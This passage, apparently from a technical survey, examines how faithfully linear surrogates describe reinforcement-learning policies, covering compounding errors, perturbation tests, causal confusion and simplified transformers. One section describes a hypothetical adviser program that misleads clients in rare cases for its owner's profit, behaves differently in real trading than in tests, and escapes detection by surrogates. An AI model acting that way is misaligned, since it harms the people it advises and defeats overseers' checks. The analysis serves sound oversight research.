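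Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this situation, and one of their examples is distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student. They measure the mismatch by the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over rollouts, which is 0 for identical policies and at most 2. In their worst cases, the surrogate's class contains a rule with a squared distance of ε², but the standard fit, which minimises log loss, selects one whose squared distance is of order ε²T, up to a constant ceiling. With ε² = 0.001 and T = 200, the squared distance could rise to something like 0.2.

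Changing the loss has limited benefit. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that sums a separate loss for each step, including online methods such as DAgger, has a worst-case factor that grows at least in proportion to T. A different estimator avoids this growth but requires a minimax optimisation that is impractical to compute. They also study computing time for policies that apply a softmax to weighted sums of fixed features, the same form as a linear surrogate. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better than proportional growth for these policies, although with two actions, more computing time can reduce the factor by any chosen constant. Many surrogates will do better than these worst cases, but a researcher can't rely on the log-loss guarantee instead of testing a linear surrogate of a network with live replay.

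### Weighting decisions by advantage

If a linear rule has to make some mistakes, it should make cheap ones. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, build this into the fit with an algorithm called EXPLAIN. The *advantage* of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

its expected return compared with the policy's average in that state. If the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, its own action has an advantage of zero and every other action's is zero or negative. VIPER gives each state one weight. The advantage also distinguishes between mistakes within a state, so a slightly weak push costs less than a disastrous one.

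The method starts from a lower bound on the surrogate's return, which Dispoto and colleagues adapt from earlier work on improving policies safely. If J is expected discounted return, π the policy and g the surrogate, then

J(g) − J(π) ≥ Ā − [γ / (2(1 − γ)³)] · D².

Here Ā is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions, added up over the states the policy visits, with later visits discounted. D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The preceding line of the derivation omits the square on D. This is probably a misprint, because the difference enters once through the states visited and again through the advantages.

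At a discount of 0.99, the bound is very loose. The fraction in front of D² is 0.99/(2 × 0.01³), or 495,000. If each reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can get a total reward above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Even when the surrogate's probabilities never differ from the policy's by more than 0.01, the bound subtracts about 50 points. If the policy is certain to go left in one rare state and the surrogate is certain to go right, it subtracts at least 495,000. Almost any linear surrogate of a network will have such a state, so in practice the bound gives no useful guarantee.

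The bound mainly motivates the two terms of the training objective. EXPLAIN adjusts the weights of a softmax regression to raise the average advantage, while a penalty weighted by η discourages differences from the policy's probabilities. The bound uses the difference in the worst state, but Dispoto and colleagues penalise a sum of squared differences. They set η to 0.01 in one task and 0.001 in another, far below the bound's coefficient of 495,000, although the two coefficients multiply different quantities.

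EXPLAIN needs only a fixed log with a Q-value for every action in each state, so it can be used where DAgger can't. But the surrogate never trains on the states it reaches through its own mistakes. The advantages show which errors lose the most return if the policy takes over afterwards, but not how the surrogate will act once it has left the policy's usual states.

Dispoto and colleagues tested the method in three tasks, averaging over six random seeds:

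- **Inverted pendulum.** They trained a DQN network to balance a pole on a cart with 100 numbered actions. The force was three times the sine of an angle that ran from 0 to 4π across the actions, so several action numbers produced nearly the same force. Imitation alone gave a linear policy with a return close to the network's, and adding the advantage raised the average return and reduced its variance.
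- **Mountain car.** With 50 levels of force, the linear rule again performed comparably to the network, but imitation alone was enough. Small errors have little effect in this task.
- **Order book.** The expert, a set of boosted trees, bought, sold or stayed out of a financial asset using prices, volumes and the time. The surrogate's profits were satisfactory compared with the expert's, and its weights came down to one comparison: buy if the volume of the best bids exceeds that of the best offers, and sell if it is smaller.

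The pendulum result is the best evidence for the advantage term, but the task suits that term unusually well. Plain imitation penalises the surrogate for choosing action 20 when the network chose action 30, even if both push equally hard. Dispoto and colleagues deliberately created many such duplicate actions. They also compared EXPLAIN only with its own imitation term alone, not with DAgger or VIPER.

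The order book task hardly tests whether errors accumulate. The market data are historical, so buying one unit doesn't change the next price, and the reward depends only on the present action and the next price change. A wrong trade loses money once, but the market data that follow are the same for the surrogate as for the expert. The rule's reported profit also excludes transaction costs, which could matter a great deal for a strategy that trades whenever the balance of volumes changes. For all three tasks, the paper reports returns but not how closely the surrogate's actions match the expert's, so its results support using the surrogates as replacements more than as predictors of the expert's actions.

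### High agreement with a low return

Qian and colleagues report both measures in *ReShap*. They fitted decision trees, logistic regressions and linear regressions to states from 1,000 rollouts per network, then let each surrogate play. The linear regressions predicted the action's number and rounded it, a mistake covered earlier. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its network's return. Road Runner is an Atari game with 18 actions, and the lander is a simulated spacecraft with four.

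| Task and network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

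The table omits the A2C networks for the two Atari games because each took the same action in every recorded state. The Ms. Pac-Man network took action 8 in all 173,506 states, and the Road Runner network took action 4 in all 278,159. A surrogate that always takes the same action as the network also earns 100 per cent of its return, so live replay is no more informative here than agreement. The networks' action probabilities may still have varied between states, in which case a surrogate fitted to them would have had something to learn.

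The printed rules show how the linear regressions crash the lander. Action 0 does nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. The rule for the PPO network is

1.81 − 0.0252x − 0.575y − 0.676vₓ − 2.69v_y + 1.12θ + 4.57ω − 0.536c_L − 1.12c_R,

where x and y are position, vₓ and v_y velocity, θ the tilt and ω its rate of change, and the c's record whether each leg touches the ground. Qian and colleagues give an example state with the craft high up (x = 0.017, y = 1.374), drifting sideways at 0.557 and falling at 0.58, with θ = −0.014 and ω = −0.05. The sum is 1.96, so the rule correctly fires the main engine to slow the fall. If the craft falls at 1.0 instead, with everything else the same, the sum is 3.09 and the rule fires the right engine. The faster the craft falls, the higher the action number, and above a speed of about 0.78 the rule stops braking and starts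 to tip the craft over.

If the craft fails to brake in time even once, it enters states where the rule no longer brakes at all. The logistic regression for the same network fires the main engine at both speeds, and by a wider margin at the higher one. Both rules are linear in the same eight features, so the crash comes from treating the action numbers as a scale. On the cart and pole task, which has only two actions, Qian and colleagues found that linear regression did about as well as the rules of Li and colleagues.

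The percentages need careful interpretation because they depend on how good each network was. A safe landing in this simulator usually earns 200 to 300 points. If the DQN network's logistic regression earned no more than 300, then 198.4 per cent means that the network itself earned at most about 151, so it probably flew poorly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the DQN network earned 40 points and the PPO network 250. The DQN network's logistic regression would then have earned 79 points and its tree 18, a difference of 61. The PPO network's logistic regression would have earned 248 and its tree 205, a difference of 43. These differences would be fairly similar in points, although they look completely different as percentages, and the surrogate at 99.1 per cent would fly far better than the one at 198.4 per cent.

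If the network's own return is negative, a higher percentage means a worse surrogate. For example, if the network earns −100, a surrogate at 198.4 per cent earns −198. The DQN lander's baseline is unlikely to be negative, since −1,471 per cent of −100 would be +1,471 points, several times what a landing can earn. But this is a risk in tasks where the reward is −1 per step. A car that takes 120 steps to leave the valley has 120 per cent of the return of one that takes 100. Reporting raw returns for the surrogate, the network and a random policy would avoid both problems.

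The DQN lander is also the clearest case in which the surrogate with higher agreement earned the lower return. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0 per cent of states and kept 45.6 per cent of its return. Logistic regression agreed in 73.0 per cent but earned almost twice the network's return. The tree may have made fewer but more harmful errors. By the identity given earlier, a surrogate can earn more than its network only by disagreeing with it in states where taking the surrogate's action and then following the network gives a higher expected return than following the network throughout. A weak network is likely to have many such states.

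Because of results like this, Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. That is reasonable for choosing a surrogate to replace the network, but if the aim is to describe the network, a return of 198.4 per cent is as much a mismatch as one of 45.6 per cent, since in both cases the surrogate flies differently from the network.

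## Perturbed inputs and changed conditions

A surrogate can match its policy in every recorded state and still respond to the wrong feature. To test for this, researchers can add noise to the state, change one feature while keeping the rest fixed, change the action the policy takes, or put the policy in a new environment. They then check whether the policy and the surrogate respond in the same way. A surrogate may pass one of these tests and fail another.

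### Four tests

Researchers simulate an imperfect sensor by adding a small random amount to every feature of the state. They give the same noisy state to the policy and the surrogate and record how much each output changes. A faithful surrogate must predict the size and direction of each change in the policy's output. A linear surrogate's output changes by w₁ε₁ + … + wₙεₙ, where the w's are its weights and the ε's are the amounts added, so it can do this only if its weights are close to the policy's gradients in the states tested.

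Changing a single feature tests one weight at a time. Suppose researchers tilt the pole one degree further but leave the cart's position and both velocities unchanged. A surrogate with weight w on the angle predicts that the policy's output will change by w times the change in angle, whatever the state. A surrogate that doesn't use the angle predicts no change. If the surrogate uses both the angle and its square, researchers have to recalculate both.

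To test a change of action, researchers briefly override the policy, for example by pushing the cart left when the policy would have pushed right, and then let the policy resume control. The surrogate must predict the policy's actions in the states that follow. Some simplified models predict return instead of actions, and those must predict how much the override reduces the return.

A policy that has stopped learning and has no memory is the same function in every environment. A longer pole or a steeper valley changes only which states the policy encounters. A faithful surrogate must predict what the policy does in those states, even if the policy fails to balance the longer pole. The line fitted to tanh(x) over a narrow range would fail to do so once a new environment produced large values of x.

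### A stand-in for the right feature

Suppose the policy's action equals x₁, but the surrogate uses only x₂. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. For a car, x₁ might be the distance to the vehicle in front and x₂ the car's speed, since drivers usually leave more room when they go faster. The best linear surrogate is 0.95x₂, and its R² on logged data is 0.95², or about 0.90.

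If we redraw x₂ at random in every state, independently of x₁, the policy's actions stay the same, but the surrogate's mean squared error rises to 1 + 0.95² = 1.90, so its R² is −0.90. For any correlation ρ between the features, the surrogate's R² is ρ² on the log and −ρ² after the redraw. A stand-in feature that predicts the actions better on the log therefore gets a larger weight and causes larger errors once the features are no longer correlated.

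Changing one feature at a time shows that the surrogate relies on the wrong feature. Raising x₁ by 1 raises the policy's action by 1 but doesn't change the surrogate's output. Raising x₂ by 1 changes the surrogate's output by 0.95 but has no effect on the policy's action.

A test with random noise could easily miss the same fault. If researchers add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature, R² on the noisy states is 0.88, hardly lower than before. The policy and the surrogate also look about equally sensitive, since the noise typically changes the policy's output by 0.1 and the surrogate's by 0.095. Researchers can see that these changes are unrelated only by comparing them state by state.

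In a new environment, the surrogate's R² depends on how correlated the features still are. If their correlation becomes r and their variances stay the same, R² is 1.9r − 0.90. With the policy and the surrogate unchanged, R² is 0.62 at a correlation of 0.8 and only 0.05 at 0.5.

Adding x₁ to the surrogate's features solves the problem completely only if the surrogate receives its exact value. Least squares then gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. If the surrogate's input for x₁ instead contains random error with a tenth of the feature's own variance, as it might when separate software has to locate objects on a screen, the weights become 0.49 on x₁ and 0.48 on x₂. R² on the log is 0.95, higher than without x₁, but nearly half the weight is on a feature the policy doesn't use, so redrawing x₂ lowers R² to 0.49.

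### Causal confusion in driving and control

Policies that learn by imitating an expert can develop the same fault. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Both receive images of the road, but one network's images also show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both predict the recorded actions well, but the network with the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, nothing prompts it to start braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes.

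De Haan and colleagues then produced the fault deliberately in five tasks: the car in the valley, a simulated hopping robot and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They gave one group of imitators the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a number drawn on the screen. The other group saw random noise instead, or the ordinary screen. All the imitators predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, they had a lower held-out error than the other group but played worse.

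They also cite a comparison by Wang and colleagues of two imitators driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of them received the car's past positions.

| Imitator | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures are probably its logarithm. The imitator with more information predicted better but drove about half as far. The difference in collisions is less certain, because the standard deviations are 5.72 and 2.55.

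The same danger applies to a surrogate that uses the policy's previous action as a feature. For example, the baseline rule that repeats the previous action receives the policy's action in logged replay. In live replay it receives its own previous action, so it repeats its first action for the whole run.

De Haan and colleagues describe the remedy in terms of interventions. The log records how the expert acts when the light happens to be on, but researchers need to know how the expert would act if somebody switched it on, written as p(A | do(X)), where A is the action and X the state. A driver would not brake just because somebody switched on the light.

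De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the features, so n features give 2ⁿ candidate policies. To find the best subset, they either run some of the candidates or ask the expert about states where the candidates disagree. For the car and the hopping robot, running candidates identified the right features after tens of episodes. In the Atari games, running candidates helped but asking the expert did not. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

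Researchers who study a surrogate can switch the light on and query the network. Later work has looked for other remedies when the expert is human. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find confusing features and hide them from the imitator, and tests this method on the cart and pole. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look.

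### Swapping objects in Atari games

Sieusahai and Guzdial tested their Atari surrogates under changed conditions and with changed features. To change the conditions, they used five new rollouts that started with 25 to 29 idle steps, compared with 0 to 24 in the originals. They also repeated the work with "sticky" actions, where the game ignores the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeats the last action. The table gives accuracy for five of the thirteen games.

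| Game | Original rollouts | Unseen rollouts | Original, sticky | Unseen, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 92.3% | 98.2% | 85.6% | 96.3% |
| Seaquest | 93.2% | 99.0% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 99.5% | 78.0% | 65.3% |
| Demon Attack | 87.7% | 67.8% | 79.6% | 64.6% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 58.0% | 77.6% | 76.2% |

The figures for the original rollouts come from held-out parts of the data. Sieusahai and Guzdial take the high scores on unseen rollouts as a sign that the surrogates learned the agents' general behaviour. But a few more idle steps are a mild change, and without sticky actions the new rollouts may closely resemble the old ones. In Space Invaders, accuracy on unseen rollouts is 34 points lower with sticky actions than without them.

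They attribute the fall in Boxing to missing features. A boxer's best move depends on the opponent's relative position, but the surrogate receives only each object's position on the screen. A decision tree that tests one position at a time has to learn the same reaction separately for each part of the ring. A weighted sum could use the gap between the boxers by giving their positions opposite weights.

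But the two Boxing scores may come from different kinds of model. A fully grown decision tree usually gives its chosen action a probability of 1, so each error incurs the largest cross-entropy penalty the scoring software allows, about 34.5. Averaged over all predictions, an error rate of 25.9 per cent should then give a cross-entropy of about 8.9, close to the published 8.87 for the original Boxing rollouts. The same calculation gives 14.5 for the unseen rollouts, but the published figure is 1.33. That suggests a model with less extreme probabilities, perhaps the ensemble of trees that Sieusahai and Guzdial also used. With sticky actions, the cross-entropies on both sets of rollouts are consistent with a single tree, and the Boxing score falls by only 1.4 points. The Demon Attack score still falls by 15 points, which makes Demon Attack the more reliable example of a surrogate that fails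 on new rollouts.

Sieusahai and Guzdial changed the features of objects on the screen to test whether the surrogate and the agent rely on the same objects. They ranked the objects by their Shapley values in an ensemble of 100 trees and took the top 10 per cent. They made 800 altered versions of each state by replacing those objects' features with values from other states, and kept the version that most reduced the surrogate's confidence in its original action. They then showed that version to the agent. Across 200 states per game, the agent changed its action 72 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 41 per cent in Asterix to 95 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man.

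The result is some evidence that the surrogates found objects that matter, because if a surrogate had relied on a stand-in that the agent ignored, swapping it would not have changed the agent's action. How strong the evidence is is hard to say without a comparison with swapping unimportant objects, since an agent that changes its action after almost any disturbance would score just as high. In Boxing, where the surrogate was least accurate, the agent changed its action 86 per cent of the time. In Gopher, the surrogate was 98 per cent accurate on unseen rollouts, but the agent changed its action only 47 per cent of the time.

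The test also counts any change in the agent's action as a success, but a faithful surrogate must predict which action the agent will switch to. Sieusahai and Guzdial could have checked this with the same altered states.

### Changing the actions

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (ICLR 2026), Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) perturb the policy's actions instead of its inputs. At each step they add a small random shift to the action before it takes effect. They then record the total reward, Y, and fit a model in which Y is a linear function of a single cause, Z, plus noise. The function τ calculates Z from the states and actions of a rollout, and the function ω calculates how far a given set of shifts should move Z.

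The fit aims for *interventional consistency*, which means that shifting the actions in the simulator and then calculating Z and Y should give the same distribution as shifting Z in the simple model by the amount ω gives. For example, if a little extra torque at step 10 raises Z by 2 according to ω, and each unit of Z adds 3 points, then rollouts with that extra torque must score 6 points higher on average. Fitting a surrogate to a log of unperturbed rollouts does not impose this condition.

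Like a linear surrogate, τ is a weighted sum of features. Each feature is a bump that responds when one variable is near a certain value at a certain step. The pendulum has three variables, 200 steps and 128 bumps for each variable at each step, so τ has about 77,000 weights. That is too many to read as a list, so Kekić and colleagues show them as heat maps of value against time.

They studied two pendulum policies in this way. The first received more reward when the pendulum started on the right and swung clockwise than when it started on the left and swung anticlockwise, although the task is symmetric. Separate averages for the two kinds of start confirmed the difference. The second policy often failed to hold the pendulum at the top, letting it tip over in one direction and then taking it through a full turn to recover. The heat map for ω showed that more torque in the opposite direction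 would have raised the reward.

An earlier version of the method, in which τ is linear in the raw variables, found the second policy's fault but missed the first policy's bias. A single weight on the angle at each step can show whether larger angles are better or worse on average, but not that one range of angles is good and the ranges on either side are bad.

The method also worked on a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. It showed that the arm sometimes swung forward too early and had more trouble with balls that bounced near the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with these findings.

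Kekić and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of systems with additive noise, an exactly consistent model is unique apart from the scale and zero point of Z. This guarantee is stronger than any available for a linear surrogate with correlated features. But the models for the pendulum and the robot are only approximately consistent, so the proof doesn't apply to them. These models explain which swings earn a high return, but they can't predict the torque the policy will apply next. The method also needs ten million rollouts per policy, 100 for each of 100,000 sets of shifts.

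Researchers could use the same kind of shifts to test an ordinary linear surrogate by comparing its outputs with the policy's in the resulting states. Whether this exposes a stand-in feature depends on how the shifts affect that feature. In the example above, suppose the shifts add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 to x₁. If x₂ does not change, R² falls from 0.90 to 0.72. If x₂ changes by the same amount as x₁, R² rises to 0.92.

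### Simplified transformers on new structures

A simplification that replaces only part of a network can still fail when conditions change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They simplified a model, checked that it still made the same predictions on familiar data, and then tested it on unfamiliar data. Linear surrogates of policies can be tested with this type of comparison, although the transformers were not control policies and their simplified versions were not linear surrogates.

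Friedman and colleagues trained transformers to close brackets in the right order. The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed one. It does this using *attention*, a calculation that scores earlier positions for relevance. Friedman and colleagues simplified the internal vectors used to compute these scores by keeping only the directions in which the vectors varied most over 1,000 training sequences.

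With four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Studying the simplified model would therefore have led someone to greatly underestimate how well the original generalises.

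Another simplification, in which Friedman and colleagues made the model give all its attention to the highest-scoring position, had the opposite effect. It made little difference on familiar patterns or on new ones of familiar depth. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the simplified model was slightly more accurate about brackets than the original, which was right about 75 per cent of the time. This made it a less faithful description of the original, much as Eshbaugh's surrogate estimated house values in rich districts better than its network did.

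They suggest that the directions with the most variation may capture strong features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but miss weaker ones that matter only in unusual cases. Choosing the directions from more varied data might help, though a feature can be important without varying much, like the pole's angle under a steady policy.

Friedman and colleagues also trained models to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on other programming languages, but did no worse on Java code with deeper nesting. This drop in agreement was largest for tasks that require exact use of earlier text, such as repeating a name. When they simplified one attention head that seemed to do this copying, the model made the same prediction as the original for 75 per cent of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61 per cent in other languages.

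### Perturbations that could never happen

Some of these tests create states that no rollout would contain. In the logged data of the worked example, the gap between x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.32. Redrawing x₂ gives about half the states a gap more than three times that size, compared with about one in 370 expected in the log. In the car example, many of these states would have a car at motorway speed almost touching the vehicle in front.

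Hooker and Mentch (2019) object to tests of this kind in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. In their example, a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, so shuffling the pregnancy column makes it give predictions for pregnant men. The training data contain no such patients, so these predictions depend on how the model happens to extrapolate. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the further examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born.

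Shuffling can considerably distort importance rankings when features are correlated. Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known weighted sum of ten features, the first five of which had the same weight. When they gave two of those five a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to rely more on these two than on the other three, and often ranked the two above a feature whose true weight was 20 per cent larger. For linear regressions, the ranking stayed correct. In a simpler case, the outcome depended only on x₁, and a forest was trained on 200 points. Its predictions depended little on x₂ where there were data, but varied with both features in the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low.

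*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues in reply that the right test depends on the question. Someone who wants to learn about biology from a model should respect the correlations in the data. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what the model responds to, so breaking those correlations is reasonable. A surrogate is also meant to describe the model. The predictions of Hooker and Mentch's forest did depend on x₂ in the empty corners, so a test that reports this dependence describes the forest correctly, even though it misdescribes the data.

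The combination of high speed and short distance never appeared in these rollouts, but it could still appear with a faulty speed sensor, in a new environment, or if the surrogate drifts after its own mistakes.

Still, a network's output far from its training data depends largely on chance details of training. Hooker and Mentch found that the apparent effect of a feature varied more from one trained network to the next when the features were correlated. A mismatch far from the training data matters little if the surrogate is only meant to predict the policy in ordinary conditions. Extreme changes may also trigger behaviour that never appears in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) raises this concern about changes to a network's internal activations.

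Researchers can often expose a stand-in feature without leaving the realistic range. Borgonovo and colleagues convert the features to a normal scale so that no value falls outside its usual range, then predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. In the worked example, this means redrawing x₂ from the values that normally occur with the current x₁. The new states are as realistic as the old ones, so the surrogate's R² is still 0.90. Comparing outputs between the old and new states reveals the fault, because the surrogate's output typically changes by 0.42 while the policy's doesn't change at all.

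The choice between realistic and unrealistic combinations of inputs also affects Shapley values, so it can change the rule printed by SILVER, the method of Li and colleagues. SILVER keeps the correlations between inputs. In the worked example, when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, it credits x₁ with 0.525 of the action and x₂ with 0.475, although the policy does not use x₂. Averaging over independently drawn values would give x₂ no credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that averages that keep the correlations can mislead. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend breaking the correlations in almost all cases, while Aas and colleagues recommend keeping them in risk management.

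Perturbing the actions instead of the inputs mostly avoids physically impossible states, because the environment produces the new states. For example, a few random touches on the brake or accelerator will give a car combinations of speed and distance that a steady policy never produces. But actions can only separate features that can vary independently in the environment. Pushing a pendulum can't vary the sine and cosine of its angle independently, because the angle determines both.

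## When the same actions come from a different process

A surrogate can use the right features and still misdescribe how its policy selects actions. Fitting uses only the policy's recorded outputs, so two policies that give the same output in every recorded state produce the same surrogate weights, however differently the two networks work inside. Statisticians say that data do not *identify* a process when several processes could have produced them, and a log of states and actions almost never identifies the process inside a policy.

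Two policies that act differently can have the same least-squares surrogate. For a given set of states, the fitted weights depend only on the average of the policy's output and on its covariance with each feature. Suppose x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One policy outputs x and another outputs x + 0.2(x² − 1). The extra term averages zero and is uncorrelated with x, so the best line for both policies is x. R² is 1 for the first policy and 0.93 for the second. The lower score shows that the line leaves something out, but it doesn't show whether that is a slight curve, a missing feature or a second rule that applies in a few states.

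### An adviser that misleads in one case in a hundred

Suppose a program advises clients on shares. The feature x measures how strongly the evidence favours buying, with mean 0 and variance 1. An honest program recommends wx, where w is a positive weight. A positive result means "buy" and a negative one means "sell". A second program does the same except in the 1 per cent of cases where its owner profits if the client trades the wrong way, when it recommends −wx. How often these cases occur does not depend on x.

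The covariance between x and the second program's recommendation is 0.99w − 0.01w = 0.98w. Since x has a variance of 1, this is also the fitted weight. Reversing a recommendation doesn't change its size, so the recommendations still have a variance of w², and R² is 0.98², or 0.96. The surrogate's recommendation has the same sign as the program's in 99 per cent of cases, and Cohen's kappa is 0.98. But when the program misleads a client, the surrogate always predicts the honest advice.

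A third program, honest but imprecise, gets the same weight and R². It recommends 0.98wx plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of about 0.2w. The last column assumes that x is also normally distributed.

| Program | Fitted weight | R² | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | w | 1 | 100% |
| Misleads in 1% of cases | 0.98w | 0.96 | 99% |
| Honest but imprecise | 0.98w | 0.96 | 94% |

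The surrogate predicts "buy" or "sell" better for the misleading program than for the imprecise one. The imprecise program's errors switch its advice between "buy" and "sell" mostly when the evidence is close to neutral and the advice hardly matters, while the misleading program reverses strong recommendations as readily as weak ones.

Giving the surrogate the condition as a separate feature does not help. Let z be 1 when the owner profits from bad advice and 0 otherwise. Least squares gives z a weight of zero, because the average recommendation is zero in both kinds of case. The condition acts through an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The program's exact rule is

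wx − 2w·xz,

so the surrogate needs the product xz as a feature. If the evidence favoured buying on average, with x having a mean of m, then z would get a weight of −2wm. The surrogate would then be right about the average recommendation in the misleading cases, but it would still predict more buying as the evidence improved, when the program recommends less.

Researchers who suspect the condition can add the product of the relevant features to the linear model. Researchers who don't suspect it would have to search for the product, and 20 features have 190 products of two and 1,140 products of three. They would need a product of three if the program misled clients only when the clients were inexperienced and its owner profited.

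They also need to have recorded such a case. If the condition holds in 1 per cent of cases, the chance of missing it in n independent cases is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. So researchers need about 300 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the condition at least once, and about 1,570 for the same chance of seeing it at least ten times. If the condition depends on the client rather than the trade, they need 300 clients, however many trades each one makes. If it holds once in 10,000 cases, they need about 30,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. And if the program misleads only in real trading, researchers can't observe this in test cases, however many they run.

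A policy's predictability may be deliberate, since developers can train policies to be easier or harder for a surrogate to model, as Shymanski and Sen (2026) discuss in *SARL*.

### Formulas for human judges

Psychologists argued about this problem when they fitted linear models to clinicians' judgments. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, imagined a judge whose ratings could be predicted with 95 per cent accuracy by X + Y, where X and Y are two pieces of information. The formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². Hoffman concluded that nobody could say which formula the judge was "using", and that even perfect prediction would not mean that researchers had discovered the mental process. The two formulas do differ when X + Y is negative, because the square root is never negative, so a case with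 a negative sum would rule out at least one of them.

Hoffman took the word *paramorphic* from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, which optical tests can distinguish. The formula is correct and useful but incomplete, and Hoffman thought the same was true of a mathematical model of a judge.

Hoffman argued that a model need not resemble what happens inside the judge, because its purpose is to predict one set of events from another and to suggest further tests. He used "mental process" to mean only the relation between information and judgement. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) defend such models on similar grounds, and add that people learn complex tasks better when they see the weights that describe their own judgements than when they see only whether they were right. *Determinants of linear judgment*, by Karelaia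 and Hogarth, covers about five decades of this research, drawing on 259 task environments from 78 papers.

Hoffman's data make it tempting to infer that a judge uses the simple rule that matches his ratings. One psychologist, D, rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said he looked for patterns; for instance, two of the scores affected his rating only when both were very high or both very low. Hoffman built a model from this account that included products of scores and gave less weight to values near the average. Its correlation with D's ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman remarked that people may like to think they are more complex than they are, but he also warned against generalising from one judge.

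By Hoffman's own argument, the result doesn't settle how D made his ratings. D may have added up the scores and been mistaken about his own method. He may also have used patterns that a weighted sum approximates well, as an equally weighted sum approximated the products in the ellipse study. Or Hoffman may have translated D's account into the wrong formula.

Norman Anderson and James Shanteau argued in *Weak inference with linear models* (1977) that a high correlation between a linear model and a person's judgements is weak evidence that the person combines information by adding it. Birnbaum had already shown with hypothetical data, in *The Devil Rides Again* (1973), that a wrong model can correlate better with judgements than the right one. In *Note on functional measurement and data analysis* (1977), Anderson argued that algebraic models need proper tests of goodness of fit.

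Suppose, for example, that a judge scores two qualities from 2 to 4 and multiplies the scores, while a researcher records the same qualities as x and y on a scale from 0 to 2. The judgement is then (x + 2)(y + 2). Over the nine combinations of whole numbers, it correlates at 0.98 with the sum x + y but only at 0.94 with the product xy. The sum fits better even though the judge multiplies, because the researcher's scale starts at 0 instead of 2, which lowers the product's correlation more than the sum's.

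Birnbaum's remedy was to test the deviations from a model's predictions instead of its overall fit. In the example, the best-fitting sum is 3x + 3y + 3. It is 1 too low when both qualities are low or both are high, and 1 too high when one is low and the other high. A judge who added the qualities and made random errors would not produce such a regular pattern.

How well Hoffman's reply works depends on how serious the errors are. A researcher who wants to know roughly how a clinician will rate the next hundred patients can accept a model that is wrong about one of them. But a client of the misleading program has little use for a surrogate that is right in 99 cases if it is wrong in the one where the program costs them money.

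A deterministic network is perfectly consistent, so any variance that a linear surrogate leaves unexplained is systematic, including the 4 per cent in the case of the misleading program. Doherty and colleagues describe the usual view of human judges, in which 1 − R² measures a judge's inconsistency. Hoffman tested this by asking his judges to rate the same profiles twice. One judge's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.836, and the linear model correlated with the ratings at 0.829. Dividing 0.829 by the square root of 0.836 corrects for the inconsistency and gives 0.907, which still leaves 17.7 per cent of the consistent variance unexplained.

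### The coin at the end of the level

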